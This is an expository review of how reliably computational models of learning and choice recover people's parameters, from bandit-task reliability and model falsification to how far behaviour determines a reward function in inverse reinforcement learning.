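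Two later studies had larger samples. *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior* (Kalender, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) tested 179 adults, including people with psychotic disorders, on a two-armed bandit with changing payouts. It fitted regression models that predict choices and models in which the player moves between hidden states. Reliability tended to be higher in healthy people than in patients, but the difference was not significant. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) retested 175 people on three bandit games after six weeks.

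The next table compares the ICCs of fitted parameters with those of simple measures that need no learning model, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win.

| Study | People | Fitted parameters | Simple measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | 47 | 0.45 to 0.63 (lapses 0.01) | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| Schaaf and colleagues, fixed payouts | 69 | 0.02 to 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
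| Schaaf and colleagues, changing payouts | 47 | 0.01 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Kalender and colleagues | 179 | 0.30 to 0.61 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| Witte and colleagues | 175 | 0.11 to 0.51 | 0.21 to 0.70 |

The fitted parameters are not clearly more reliable than simple behavioural measures in any of these studies. In Witte's study, the share of trials on which a player switched machines was more reliable than every fitted parameter. This weakens one argument for modelling, that it removes noise and so gives a purer measure of the person. A model may still be worth having because it explains how the behaviour arises, but only if that explanation is correct.

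Mkrtchian and colleagues also checked reliability by using each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. In the bandit game, the model gave the option the person chose an average probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, but the group's average parameters predicted these choices about as well. In a gambling task with offers tailored to each person, individual parameters predicted choices better than the group's did. The gambling parameters were also more reliable, with ICCs between 0.68 and 0.80. This fits the earlier finding that parameters are easier to estimate when the player has nothing to learn.

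Low reliability is not always a fault. If a person's learning rate rises with stress, it should differ between a stressful week and a calm one. *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry* notes that nobody yet knows which parameters should fluctuate, or over what periods. Schaaf and colleagues found that, in the game with fixed payouts, people under more stress had higher learning rates for losses and happier people had lower ones. They found neither link in the other game. They also made a dozen comparisons for each fitting method, so one or two would often be significant by chance.

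*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* tries to separate the causes of instability in parameter estimates. Its 39 participants decided whether to take advice whose quality changed over time, and most parameters had ICCs below 0.5. Measurement noise, which the researchers estimated from parameter recovery, accounted for a substantial part of the instability, and practice for a smaller part. Much of the instability remained unexplained. It could reflect real changes in participants' states, but concluding that requires a second measure, such as mood, that changes along with the parameter.

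### The same person in a different game

Differences between games are even larger than differences between sessions. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in a single session. In the first, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and correct choices were rewarded 70% of the time. In the second, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time, the other was always empty, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. The third was the kind of game Collins reanalysed, in which players learn which of three buttons goes with each picture and the feedback is always accurate.

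The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22 in the game with butterflies, 0.77 in the one with boxes and 0.07 in the one with pictures. Each parameter varied more between games than between people playing the same game, so the game someone played predicts her fitted learning rate better than her identity does.

The average value of a parameter can differ between games even if people keep the same ranking. Someone who learns faster than most people from boxes might also do so from pictures. Eckstein and colleagues therefore tested how well each parameter in one game predicted the same parameter in another, after allowing for age. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

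| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choice | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate for good outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate for bad outcomes | not estimated | not estimated | −0.12 |

Noisy estimates alone would lower these figures, so the researchers simulated players who used the same parameters in all three games and analysed them the same way. The simulated players' parameters in one game predicted their parameters in the others in every case. For most parameters and pairs of games, agreement was significantly lower in real people than in simulated players. Estimation error is therefore not the main problem, but the models could still be wrong.

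Randomness of choice (β) carried over best between games, as it did in Pike's study. This is relevant to reward learning, which has to assume some value of β for the people whose choices it uses. But even with a coefficient of 0.28, β in one game accounts for only about 8% of the variation in β between people in another. These games give little reason to expect that a rater's β measured on one kind of question would apply to a different kind.

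The disagreement also affects conclusions about groups. With the boxes, the learning rate for bad outcomes fell during childhood to a low at about age 13 to 15, then rose. With the pictures, it increased steadily into early adulthood. Two laboratories using different games could therefore publish conflicting accounts of how learning develops, even if both analysed their data correctly.

### Comparing patients across studies

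Pike and Robinson pooled 27 studies of mood and anxiety disorders and found that no parameter appeared in all of them. Nineteen reported an inverse temperature, 14 had separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and nine had a single learning rate. An ordinary meta-analysis of punishment learning rates therefore has to discard about half of the studies, and the rest use different tasks.

To fix this, they simulated every participant on five standard games and refit a common set of models. The table shows the difference between patients and healthy people in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean patients scored higher.

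| Parameter | Pooling the reported values | Simulating and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment learning rate | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Reward learning rate | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Inverse temperature | −0.22 | 0.00 |

The two results for the punishment learning rate are compatible, because the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.31 to 0.23. The results for inverse temperature conflict, but Pike and Robinson are cautious about theirs because their method recovered differences in sensitivity less well and they found a larger difference when they accounted for study quality.

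Simulation puts all the results on one scale, but it can't restore information that the original model discarded. If a study fitted a single learning rate, its simulated players learn equally from reward and punishment, whatever the real participants did. The method also assumes that a person's parameters would carry over to a new game. Those of Eckstein and colleagues' participants did not, and Pike and Robinson themselves say the assumption is unlikely to hold in any simple way.

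The precision of the new estimate is misleading as well. Its 95% interval runs from 0.107 to 0.108, and the significance tests have over 15 million degrees of freedom. That precision comes from running many simulations, so it is a poor guide to how much the result would change with another 3,085 people.

Even if the difference is real, it is tiny: 0.107 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between being a patient and having a high punishment learning rate. A study would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The 2026 study found a non-significant correlation of 0.07 between depressive symptoms and the punishment learning rate, which is roughly what one would expect if the meta-analysis were right but also what one would often see if there were no link. A link this weak would be of almost no use for deciding how to treat an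 individual patient.

### Traits or adjustments to the game

The poor agreement in learning rates across games could mean that people have no characteristic speed of learning, or that they adjust how they learn to suit each game, as a sensible learner should. The Kalman filter from Danwitz's game is an example of such adjustment, because it makes the same player learn at different rates in different games.

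Eckstein's box game shows how learning rates can adjust to a task. Only the correct box can contain a coin, so a player who finds one knows where to go next, and a high learning rate for good outcomes makes sense. An empty box is ambiguous, because the correct box is empty a quarter of the time. In the picture game, a wrong answer rules out a button for certain. People who did well reacted less to bad outcomes in the box game and more in the picture game.

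This could explain why people's ranking by learning rate changed between games. If everyone adjusted by the same amount, the fast learners in one game would still be fast in the next. But if some people adjust better than others, the good players will have low learning rates for bad outcomes with the boxes and high ones with the pictures, and the correlation between games will be negative. The observed correlation was negative, as this predicts, but at −0.12 it narrowly missed significance.

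On this account, a general ability to play well is what stays the same across games. Eckstein and colleagues found that people differed most in how engaged and accurate they were across all three games, which accounted for about a quarter of the variance in all the measures. Witte and colleagues found something similar for exploration. With the usual models, estimates of the same exploration strategy correlated between −0.17 and 0.39 across their three games. After simplifying the models, they found two factors that the games shared. Both were strongly related to working memory, but neither was significantly related to anxiety or depression.

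Adjustment does not explain everything, however. Feedback in the picture game is always accurate, so players should learn fast, yet their fitted learning rates were lower than in the other two games. This is probably because working memory does the fast learning in the model, and the learning rate describes only the slower process that Collins takes to be a habit. If she is right, the learning rates from the box and picture games measure largely different processes, and their failure to agree is not evidence either way about whether people have stable traits.

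There is good evidence that people adjust to the game on average, but it doesn't show whether individuals differ in some lasting way. Eckstein and colleagues suggest testing the same people on many games that together cover every combination of features, such as noisy or reliable feedback with stable or changing payouts. If the people who speed up their learning most when payouts become unstable in one game also do so in others, that adjustment would be a better candidate for a trait than the learning rate.

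## Practices adopted in cognitive modelling

### Rehearsing the experiment on simulated players

Wilson and Collins advise researchers to run the whole study on simulated players before testing people, because little can be done about poor recovery after the data are collected. The researchers simulate each candidate model over a wide range of parameter values and analyse the artificial choices with simple measures that need no model, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win or picks the better machine in the first and last ten trials. If two models look alike on every measure, the experiment is a poor test between them and the researchers should redesign it, perhaps with the extra machines or fuller feedback that helped in Spektor and Kellen's simulations.

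Before fitting any models, the modeller computes the same measures on the real choices as on the simulated ones. Wilson and Collins write that there is almost no point in fitting the models if the expected pattern is missing from the real choices. In their experience, modelling rarely uncovers a process that leaves no trace in simpler analyses.

Researchers can use simulation to estimate how many people and trials a study needs. They assume a difference of a given size between two groups, such as patients and volunteers, simulate both groups, fit the model to each simulated participant's data, and test whether the parameter estimates differ. They repeat this many times. The study's statistical power is the share of repetitions in which the test detects the difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

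More data usually help. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* simulated a perception task and found that adding either trials or participants consistently raised power. But *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (2026), which examined bandit games, warns that comparing random exploration between two groups can have low power even when the samples and the effect are large. Simulations can reveal this problem before researchers collect any data.

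### Adding reaction times

The two-stage task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a standard way of measuring how much people plan. A player first picks one of two pictures. Each picture leads to its own pair of slot machines 70% of the time and to the other picture's pair 30% of the time. The player then chooses one machine from the pair she reached. Each machine's chance of paying out changes slowly over time.

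Suppose she picks the left picture, ends up at the right picture's machines by an unlikely turn, and wins. If she simply repeats whatever was followed by a reward, she will pick left again. If she plans, she will pick right, because that is the likelier way back to the machine that paid. The usual model gives each picture a value of both kinds and mixes them:

value = (1 − w) × value from past rewards + w × planned value + a bonus for repeating the last choice

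A picture's planned value is the average of the best machine's value in each pair, weighted by the chance that the picture leads to that pair. If the best machine is worth 0.8 in the left picture's usual pair and 0.4 in the other, the left picture's planned value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the right picture's is 0.52. Researchers are most interested in the planning weight w, and have linked low planning to compulsivity, substance use and obesity.

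Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tested how well the weight w can be recovered. They simulated 100 players and fitted them with two models, one of choices alone and one of choices and reaction times. The table gives the correlations between true and recovered weights.

| Trials | Choices alone | Choices and reaction times |
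|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With choices alone, a researcher would need more than 1,000 trials to do as well as she could with 200 trials and a clock.

The second model, a drift-diffusion model, assumes that evidence for the two options accumulates noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the choice and the time it takes. The evidence drifts faster when the player values one option much more than the other, so the speed of a choice gives some information about how strongly she preferred the option she chose, which the choice alone does not.

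In this task, the speed of the second choice also carries information about the first. Planners tend to pick the picture that usually leads to the best machine. In Shahar and colleagues' simulations, the two machines in the pair containing the best one differed in value by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.27 in the other pair. Planners therefore face an easier choice, and make it faster, when the picture leads to its usual pair than when it leads to the other.

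Using reaction times does improve recovery, but the correlations in the table are probably too high for real people. Shahar and colleagues drew the true weights evenly from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.29. For their power analysis they used a standard deviation of 0.1, based on their fits to real players. If the true weights vary that little and the errors stay the same size, the correlation at 200 trials falls from 0.90 to about 0.58 with reaction times, and from 0.61 to about 0.26 without them. These lower figures may be underestimates, since hierarchical fits pull estimates together and real people may differ more than the fits suggest.

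Shahar and colleagues also tested whether planning weights were stable in real participants, using data from 554 people aged 14 to 24 who did the task twice, about 18 months apart on average. With hierarchical fits, the correlation between a person's two planning weights was 0.21 from choices alone and 0.14 with reaction times. Fitting each person separately gave 0.16 and 0.20. Adding reaction times had improved recovery, but it did not clearly make the weights more stable. The correlations may be low partly because participants changed between sessions and because the first session had only 121 trials. Shahar and colleagues also suggest that planners are slow after an unlikely turn partly because they have to drop an expectation, a process the model leaves out.

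Their power analysis also helps researchers choose between more trials and more people. Instead of fitted weights, it used two simple scores, one from choices and one from reaction times. With 200 trials and 100 people per group, simulated studies detected a difference of half a standard deviation in w only 11% of the time. A perfect measure of w would have detected it about 94% of the time. Using five times as many trials raised the detection rate from 11% to 15%, while five times as many people raised it to 53%.

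A more recent joint model had to pass a test on choices that were not used to fit it. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the game in which people learn which of three keys goes with each picture. Working memory and slow reward learning usually favour the same key, so it is hard to tell from choices alone which of them is producing the behaviour. Reaction times can help separate them, because slow learning should make people faster only gradually. In the model, evidence for each key races towards a common boundary.

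When the researchers fitted the same people's choices without reaction times, the estimated learning rates were higher. The difference could have come from an error in either model, so they tested the estimates on a second phase of the experiment. After the learning blocks, participants saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and chose the one that had been rewarded more often, without feedback. By then they could no longer hold the pictures in working memory, so their choices should depend on what they had learned slowly. The researchers predicted these choices using learning rates estimated from the first phase only.

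Among the 87 healthy participants, the choice-only model overestimated accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the joint model underestimated it by 1.9. The choice-only model's predicted probabilities were also too extreme, while the joint model's were about right. But the two models' average prediction errors across all test choices did not differ significantly, because the models agreed on the many pairs of pictures with similar values.

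This is better evidence than a recovery correlation, because real behaviour could have contradicted the estimates. It could also matter to patients, because people with schizophrenia had a lower learning rate in the joint model, as well as a working-memory deficit, and earlier models of choices alone had not shown the difference in learning. But both versions in the comparison include a reward-learning process, so the test cannot settle whether Collins is right that the slow process is a habit.

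### Estimation that tolerates noise and checks itself

Hierarchical estimation remains the most common remedy for sparse data, and Shahar and colleagues found that it helps even with a simple score. They measured how reward and the type of turn together affected whether players repeated their first choice. When they calculated this score separately for each person, the results from odd and even trials agreed at 0.52. A hierarchical regression raised agreement to 0.81. Stability over 18 months rose less, from 0.28 to 0.40. They caution that the group's influence on individual scores may make them more stable without making them more valid.

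Lapses of attention need a different remedy. One option is to add a lapse parameter e to the choice rule, so that the player chooses at random on a fraction e of trials:

P(A) = (1 − e) × softmax probability of A + e/2

If the lapse rate e is 0.1 in a two-choice task, every choice has a probability of at least 0.05, so a single careless press can't distort the fit much. But the lapse rate is another parameter to estimate, and in Mkrtchian and colleagues' study it was the one that recovered poorly and had no reliability.

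Guo and colleagues instead changed the penalty for a choice the model did not expect. One of their alternatives, the t-log function, amounts to this penalty for a choice to which the model gave probability p:

penalty = (1 − p^(1 − t)) / (1 − t)

As t approaches 1, the bounded penalty approaches the ordinary log penalty, which has no upper limit. At t = 0.5, the bounded penalty cannot exceed 2. For a choice with a probability of one in a thousand, it is 1.9, compared with 6.9 under the ordinary log penalty.

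The limit biases estimates of β when players are attentive. Suppose a player picks the better machine 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. With t = 0.5, the average penalty is lowest when the model squares those odds to 16 to 1, which means predicting 94%. In the softmax rule, squaring the odds is the same as doubling β, so estimates of β would settle at twice the true value, however many trials the researcher collected. A recovery correlation would not reveal this bias. With t = 0, the best-scoring prediction is 100%, and β rises to the highest value allowed. This may be why the method that best detected differences in learning rate in Guo's simulations could not recover the inverse temperature.

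Some choices look like noise because they come from a habit that the model omits. Wilson and Collins simulated players who preferred the left-hand machine and played ten games of 50 trials each. When they fitted a model without this preference, both α and β recovered badly, because the model could account for many choices of the left machine only as mistakes. Adding a parameter for the side bias greatly improved the recovery of both. Simpler models usually recover better, but only if the players also lack the features that the model omits.

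#### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, but the software can compute that range incorrectly. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) cites simulation-based calibration, a method for testing the computation.

1. Draw a true learning rate from the prior, for example 0.32, along with the model's other parameters.
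2. Simulate a player with those values.
3. Fit the model to her choices and take 99 independent random draws of α from the posterior distribution.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below 0.32. This count, between 0 and 99, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat all of this many times, say 1,000, with new true values.

If the computation is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, given the choices. The true value is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 0 to 99, so each rank should come up about ten times.

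When the ranks are not evenly spread, their pattern indicates what is wrong. Too many ranks near 0 and 99 mean the posterior is too narrow and often misses the true value. Too many in the middle mean it is too wide. If most ranks are low, most draws lie above the true value, so the method overestimates the parameter.

Spektor and Kellen's gambling model would have failed this test. Its 95% intervals missed the true values so often that at least a third of the ranks would have fallen in the outermost 5% of positions.

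The procedure is justified mathematically, so it needs no track record, but it tests only whether the posterior is computed correctly. If the choices contain no information about α, the correct posterior is the same as the prior, and the ranks are still uniformly distributed. Researchers therefore still need parameter recovery to check whether their estimates are precise enough to use.

### Trying to make the model reproduce the behaviour

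None of these techniques will reveal that the best-fitting model has the wrong mechanism. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) recommends simulating the fitted model to check whether it produces the behaviour being studied, and rejecting it if it does not, even if it fits better than every rival.

A model can fit well and still fail this test because researchers calculate fit by having the model predict each choice from the person's actual previous choices. Palminteri and colleagues compare this to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The forecast is often right, but using the rule to generate a year of weather would produce nothing like a real year.

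Palminteri and colleagues give the example of a game in which one symbol gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two probabilities swap after 15 trials. They simulated a player who learns by the delta rule, with some noise in her estimates, and fitted two simple models to her choices. One model stays after a win and switches after a loss. The other does not use rewards and tends to repeat the last choice. The repetition model fitted better because, although it is wrong on the trial when the player switches symbols after the swap, from the next trial on it predicts that she will stay with her new symbol, and she usually does. When they simulated both models playing the game, the repetition model could not adapt to the swap at all.

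In a second comparison, a more elaborate repetition model, which averages over many recent choices, fitted better than standard reward learning but again failed to adapt to the swap. Standard reward learning failed on another measure, because the simulated player's noisy estimates made successive choices depend on each other more than the model could reproduce. A researcher could therefore reject either model, depending on which behaviour she checks.

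Wilson and Collins give an example in which simulating a fitted model showed that it was wrong, even though it fit well. In their game, each of three pictures has a correct key. They simulated one player who learns a value for each key separately for each picture, and another who ignores the pictures. They then fitted the picture-learning model to both. It predicted the second player's choices better than the first's because the second player was less noisy. But when they simulated the model with the parameters fitted to the second player, it learned much faster than that player had.

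Palminteri and colleagues also describe a success with human participants, who saw sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories each sequence came from. In one model, errors arise when people pick an answer, so their choices should be equally variable for short and long sequences. In the other, errors arise as people weigh each pattern, so variability should grow with length. Both models had one noise parameter. Variability grew with length, which ruled out the first model.

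Some researchers test a model by simulating it with its fitted parameters, and reject it if it cannot reproduce people's behaviour. They call such a rejection definitive, whereas later evidence may always overturn a model that passes. "Definitive" is a little too strong, because if the fit is poor, or the model lacks some minor process such as a side bias, researchers may reject a mechanism that people do use. Still, Collins usefully applied this kind of test to show that reward-learning models could not reproduce people's repeated mistakes.

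Palminteri and colleagues suggest that when researchers don't know what behaviour to look for, a study may be able to skip falsification if the model and its parameters recover accurately. Their example is whether people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Recovery later proved misleading on this same question, because a model can pass a recovery test and still mistake perseveration for a learning bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues try to supply the missing behavioural test with their proposed four-machine game.

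### How many people a model comparison needs

Even a study that compares the right models can have too few participants to tell which model is more common. Payam Piray estimated in 2025 that about 60% to 80% of computational modelling studies have too little statistical power to compare their models. He also criticised the widespread use of fixed-effects model selection, which assumes that everyone follows the same model, and argued that it can produce extremely high rates of false positives.

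Fixed-effects selection adds up the log evidence from all participants. If 15 people's choices each favour model A by 1 unit of log evidence, and another 5 people's choices each favour model B by 5 units, the total favours B by 10 units, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, even though the evidence favours A for three quarters of the participants.

Random-effects selection, which *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) describes as widely used, allows different people to follow different models. It jointly estimates how common each model is and which model each person follows. In a simple version, the researcher first assumes that half of people follow each model. She then calculates the probability that each participant follows A, averages these probabilities to get a new estimate of A's share, and repeats both steps until the share stops changing.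 In the example, A's share settles at about 61%.

A fixed-effects analysis produces false positives when neither model is more common. Suppose the evidence from each person favours A or B by an amount that averages zero across people, with a standard deviation of 5 units. With 30 participants, the total has a standard deviation of about 27. About 91% of the time, it will favour one of the models by more than 3 units, which is odds of 20 to 1. A researcher using fixed effects would therefore nearly always report strong evidence for one model, and testing more people would make this more likely.

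Two commentaries dispute Piray's numbers. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* accepts that his methods are likely to be useful but objects that any power analysis depends on the assumed effect size, which here means how strongly the population favours one model. It argues that Piray's article gives this little attention, so the figure of 60% to 80% is unwarranted. It adds that it is not claiming the studies had enough power.

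The objection matters in practice because whether a study has enough participants depends on the proportion of people who follow each model, which nobody knows beforehand. Suppose a researcher could tell for certain which of two models, A and B, each person follows. If 90% of people follow A, she needs about a dozen participants for an 80% chance of showing that A is more common. If 55% follow A, she needs nearly 800.

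*Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* argues that some of Piray's assumptions make power look too low and others make it look too high. It suggests that his simulations of fixed-effects selection may have similar problems. The true share of underpowered studies is therefore unknown. The case against fixed effects is stronger than the headline figure for underpowered studies, because it does not depend on exact numbers. Fixed-effects selection adds up evidence across people as if they all followed the same model, which is a mistake whenever they differ.

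Comparing more models requires more participants. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces* notes that the probability assigned to each model, including the true one, falls as researchers add candidates. But researchers can also go wrong by leaving out a candidate, as happened in the dispute over learning biases. Simulation before the study can show whether the planned sample is large enough for all the models worth including.

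### Using flexible models to find what is missing

Researchers can compare only the models they have thought of, and even the best of these may miss a great deal. Fit alone does not show how much. Wilson and Collins point out that a perfect model would predict every choice only if people were perfectly consistent, but people are partly random and nobody knows how predictable they are.

A neural network trained on many people's choices can be used to estimate how much of a standard model's error is due to randomness in those choices. The network has no built-in delta rule or softmax rule and can learn almost any regularity, given enough data. If it predicts new choices much better than the standard model, the standard model is missing some regularity. If the two predict about equally well, the remaining errors may be mostly randomness, although a network trained on too little data would give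 the same result.

A neural network's weights do not show what process it has learned, so some researchers look for models between neural networks and conventional cognitive models. Maria Eckstein and colleagues build hybrids by replacing parts of a learning model, such as its update rule, with neural networks and keeping the rest. The part whose replacement most improves prediction is a good place to look for a process the original model lacks. Others use language models to write candidate learning rules as short programs that people can read, then keep those that best predict choices and revise them over many rounds.

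These methods address a weakness that recovery tests cannot, because the researcher does not have to think of the missing process herself. But they select models by how well they predict, and Palminteri and colleagues' repetition model shows that a model can predict well and have nothing to do with the mechanism. A program chosen from thousands of candidates may also have succeeded partly by luck. It needs at least as much checking as a model written by hand, including whether simulated data can distinguish it from its rivals and whether it reproduces people's behaviour when it plays the game.

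### How widely researchers use the checks

In 2017, few studies followed the practices that Palminteri and colleagues recommend. They surveyed about 300 papers on learning and decision-making, published since 2009 in leading journals. Most used computational models, and more than half of those compared models using a measure such as BIC. Fewer than a fifth of the studies that compared models also simulated one, and fewer still simulated the losing models. The studies often omitted both parameter recovery and model recovery. The papers came from the researchers' own collection, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole field.

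By 2019, researchers were using the two-stage task as a gold standard in studies of development, brain activity and mental illness, yet Shahar and colleagues write that nobody had published estimates of its reliability. They found 31 studies that had used the same version to measure planning. Twenty-five had 201 trials or fewer, and the rest had about 300. At 200 trials, the planning weight recovers from choices at only 0.61, even under generous assumptions.

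Recovery tests have since become much more widespread. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* describes parameter and model recovery as common, but there is still little agreement on how to do a power analysis. Gluth has also argued for simulation-based power analysis in cognitive modelling, particularly because clinical researchers and neuroscientists increasingly want to use the estimates.

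Reporting parameter recovery more often does not guarantee that researchers will act on the results. Without a common standard for adequate recovery, researchers can relax their own, as Guo and colleagues did. In their 2026 study of five tasks, Pike and colleagues openly reported that one parameter recovered poorly, but they still included it in their analysis. It supplied one of the study's two significant links with symptoms, in a test they had planned.

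In other studies, recovery checks did change the analysis. Collins switched from BIC to AIC because of model recovery results, and Danwitz and colleagues kept the properties of their game fixed after attempts to estimate them failed. Researchers can make such changes more likely by deciding, before they collect data, how accurately each parameter must be recovered for their purpose, over the range of values they expect in real people, and what they will do with a parameter that falls short.

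## How far behaviour determines a reward function

Before testing whether a method recovers the right reward, a researcher needs to know how much a person's choices could reveal about it. Several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, just as several pairs of probabilities predicted the same recall in Schweickert's memory model. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because an AI system would act the same way whichever function it learned. In other cases, the system could do the opposite of what the person wants.

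### Scale and level

A bandit player's choices determine only the product of her β and how much she values a point. Likewise, when a Boltzmann-rational person chooses between two options, the probability of each choice depends only on β times the difference between the rewards. If β is 2 and the options are worth 3 and 2.5, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and she does the same if β is 1 and they are worth 6 and 5. Adding 100 to both rewards also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

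*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this kind of ambiguity representational and describes it as superficial, in contrast to experimental ambiguity, which arises because the observer has seen the person act in too few environments. Representational ambiguity is superficial if a system only has to find the option the person likes best, but the scale of her rewards matters once the system has to weigh them against someone else's.

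### Moving reward from one step to another

When people make a series of choices, reward can also move between steps without affecting what they do. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The reward for each step goes up by the discounted potential of the state it leads to and down by the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path these changes cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

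Suppose a woman can go straight from home to work or stop at the gym on the way. The table gives two possible reward functions. The second adds a potential-based shaping term to the first, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 20 at the gym and 0 elsewhere.

| | First function | Shaped function |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 8 | 8 |
| Home to gym | 0 | 18 |
| Gym to work | 10 | −10 |
| Total via the gym, γ = 0.9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 18 − 9 = 9 |
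| Total via the gym, γ = 0.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 18 − 5 = 13 |

The first function describes someone who enjoys getting to work after exercising, and the second describes someone who loves going to the gym and hates leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the gym route is worth 1 more than the direct route under both functions, so she should take the gym route in either case. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she will sometimes take the direct route, and she will do so as often under one function as under the other.

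### What three choice models leave open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable under the three most common choice models in IRL. They assume that the choice model is correct and that the observer knows how often the person takes each action in every state. An optimal person always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes mistakes, but less often when the mistakes lose more reward. Under the third model, maximum causal entropy, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. The bonus favours plans that still work after a mistake. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train because the slightly faster route depends on catching every connection.

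Besides potential shaping, the results involve a second harmless change, which the table calls redistribution. When an action can lead to several places, redistribution raises the reward for reaching one and lowers it for another, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

| Choice model | Changes that leave behaviour the same | What behaviour settles in that environment |
|---|---|---|
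| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | Potential shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy, size of bonus known | Potential shaping and redistribution | How all policies rank |

A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. A person who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than one who never does. If she always picks the best of three options, the observer cannot learn how she ranks the other two, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person picks the second best more often than the worst. Even the first row holds only if an optimal person sometimes takes each of the best actions. If she always breaks ties the same way, her behaviour doesn't show which actions are tied.

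For the two noisy models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the choice model is right and the AI system will act in the same environment with the same discount factor. Misjudging β only rescales the rewards, which does not change the ranking of policies.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A recovery test for rewards has to compare the learned reward function with the true one, but measuring the numerical difference between them would be misleading. The two functions in the gym example produce the same behaviour even though they differ by 18 on one step and 20 on another. Conversely, a function with tiny rewards is numerically close to its own negative, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

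Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2021, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). A small EPIC distance between the learned and true reward functions limits how much true reward an AI system can lose by maximising the learned one. EPIC does not account for where actions lead in a particular environment. A 2022 measure called DARD does, but its creators did not prove such a limit. Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which they calculate in three steps.

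1. Remove the effects of shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy, work out the value V(s) of following it from each state, and replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the places the action may lead.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results. On Skalse and Abate's standard scale, 0 means that the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 is the maximum, which a function and its negative reach.

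Suppose the fixed policy in the gym example is to go straight to work. Under the first function, home has a value of 8, the gym 10 and work 0. The step from home to the gym becomes 0 − 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the other two steps become 0. Under the shaped function, the gym has a value of −10, so the same step becomes 18 − 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1. The other two are again 0, so the distance between the two functions is 0.

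The loss from maximising the wrong reward function, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, must be small when the STARC distance is small and can be large when the distance is large. Skalse and Abate prove this, and also that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. STARC is therefore the natural choice for a recovery test, at least where researchers can estimate V well.

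However, the distance holds only for one environment and one discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the step to the gym becomes −3 under the first function and 5 under the shaped one. The second step of the calculation turns these into −1 and 1, so the distance rises from 0 to 1. A recovery test should therefore measure distance both in the environment where the AI system learned the reward and in the one where it will use it.

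### When the environment or the discount factor changes

Skalse and Abate show that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause this jump, as long as actions affect what happens next. Suppose the gym's potential is −100. The reward for going there is then −90, and the reward for leaving is 110. With γ = 0.9 the gym route is still worth 9. With γ = 0.89 it is worth 7.9, so an AI system maximising this function would send the woman straight to work, even though the gym route is worth 8.9 under the original function and she would still prefer it.

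A change in where actions lead has the same effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone walks on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to land on the square directly to her right, the one diagonally up and right, or the one diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give the opposite amounts for the corresponding squares on the left, and 0 for those directly above and below her. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both functions, so she behaves the same way under either. If the grid stops being slippery, she would go right under the first function and left under the second.

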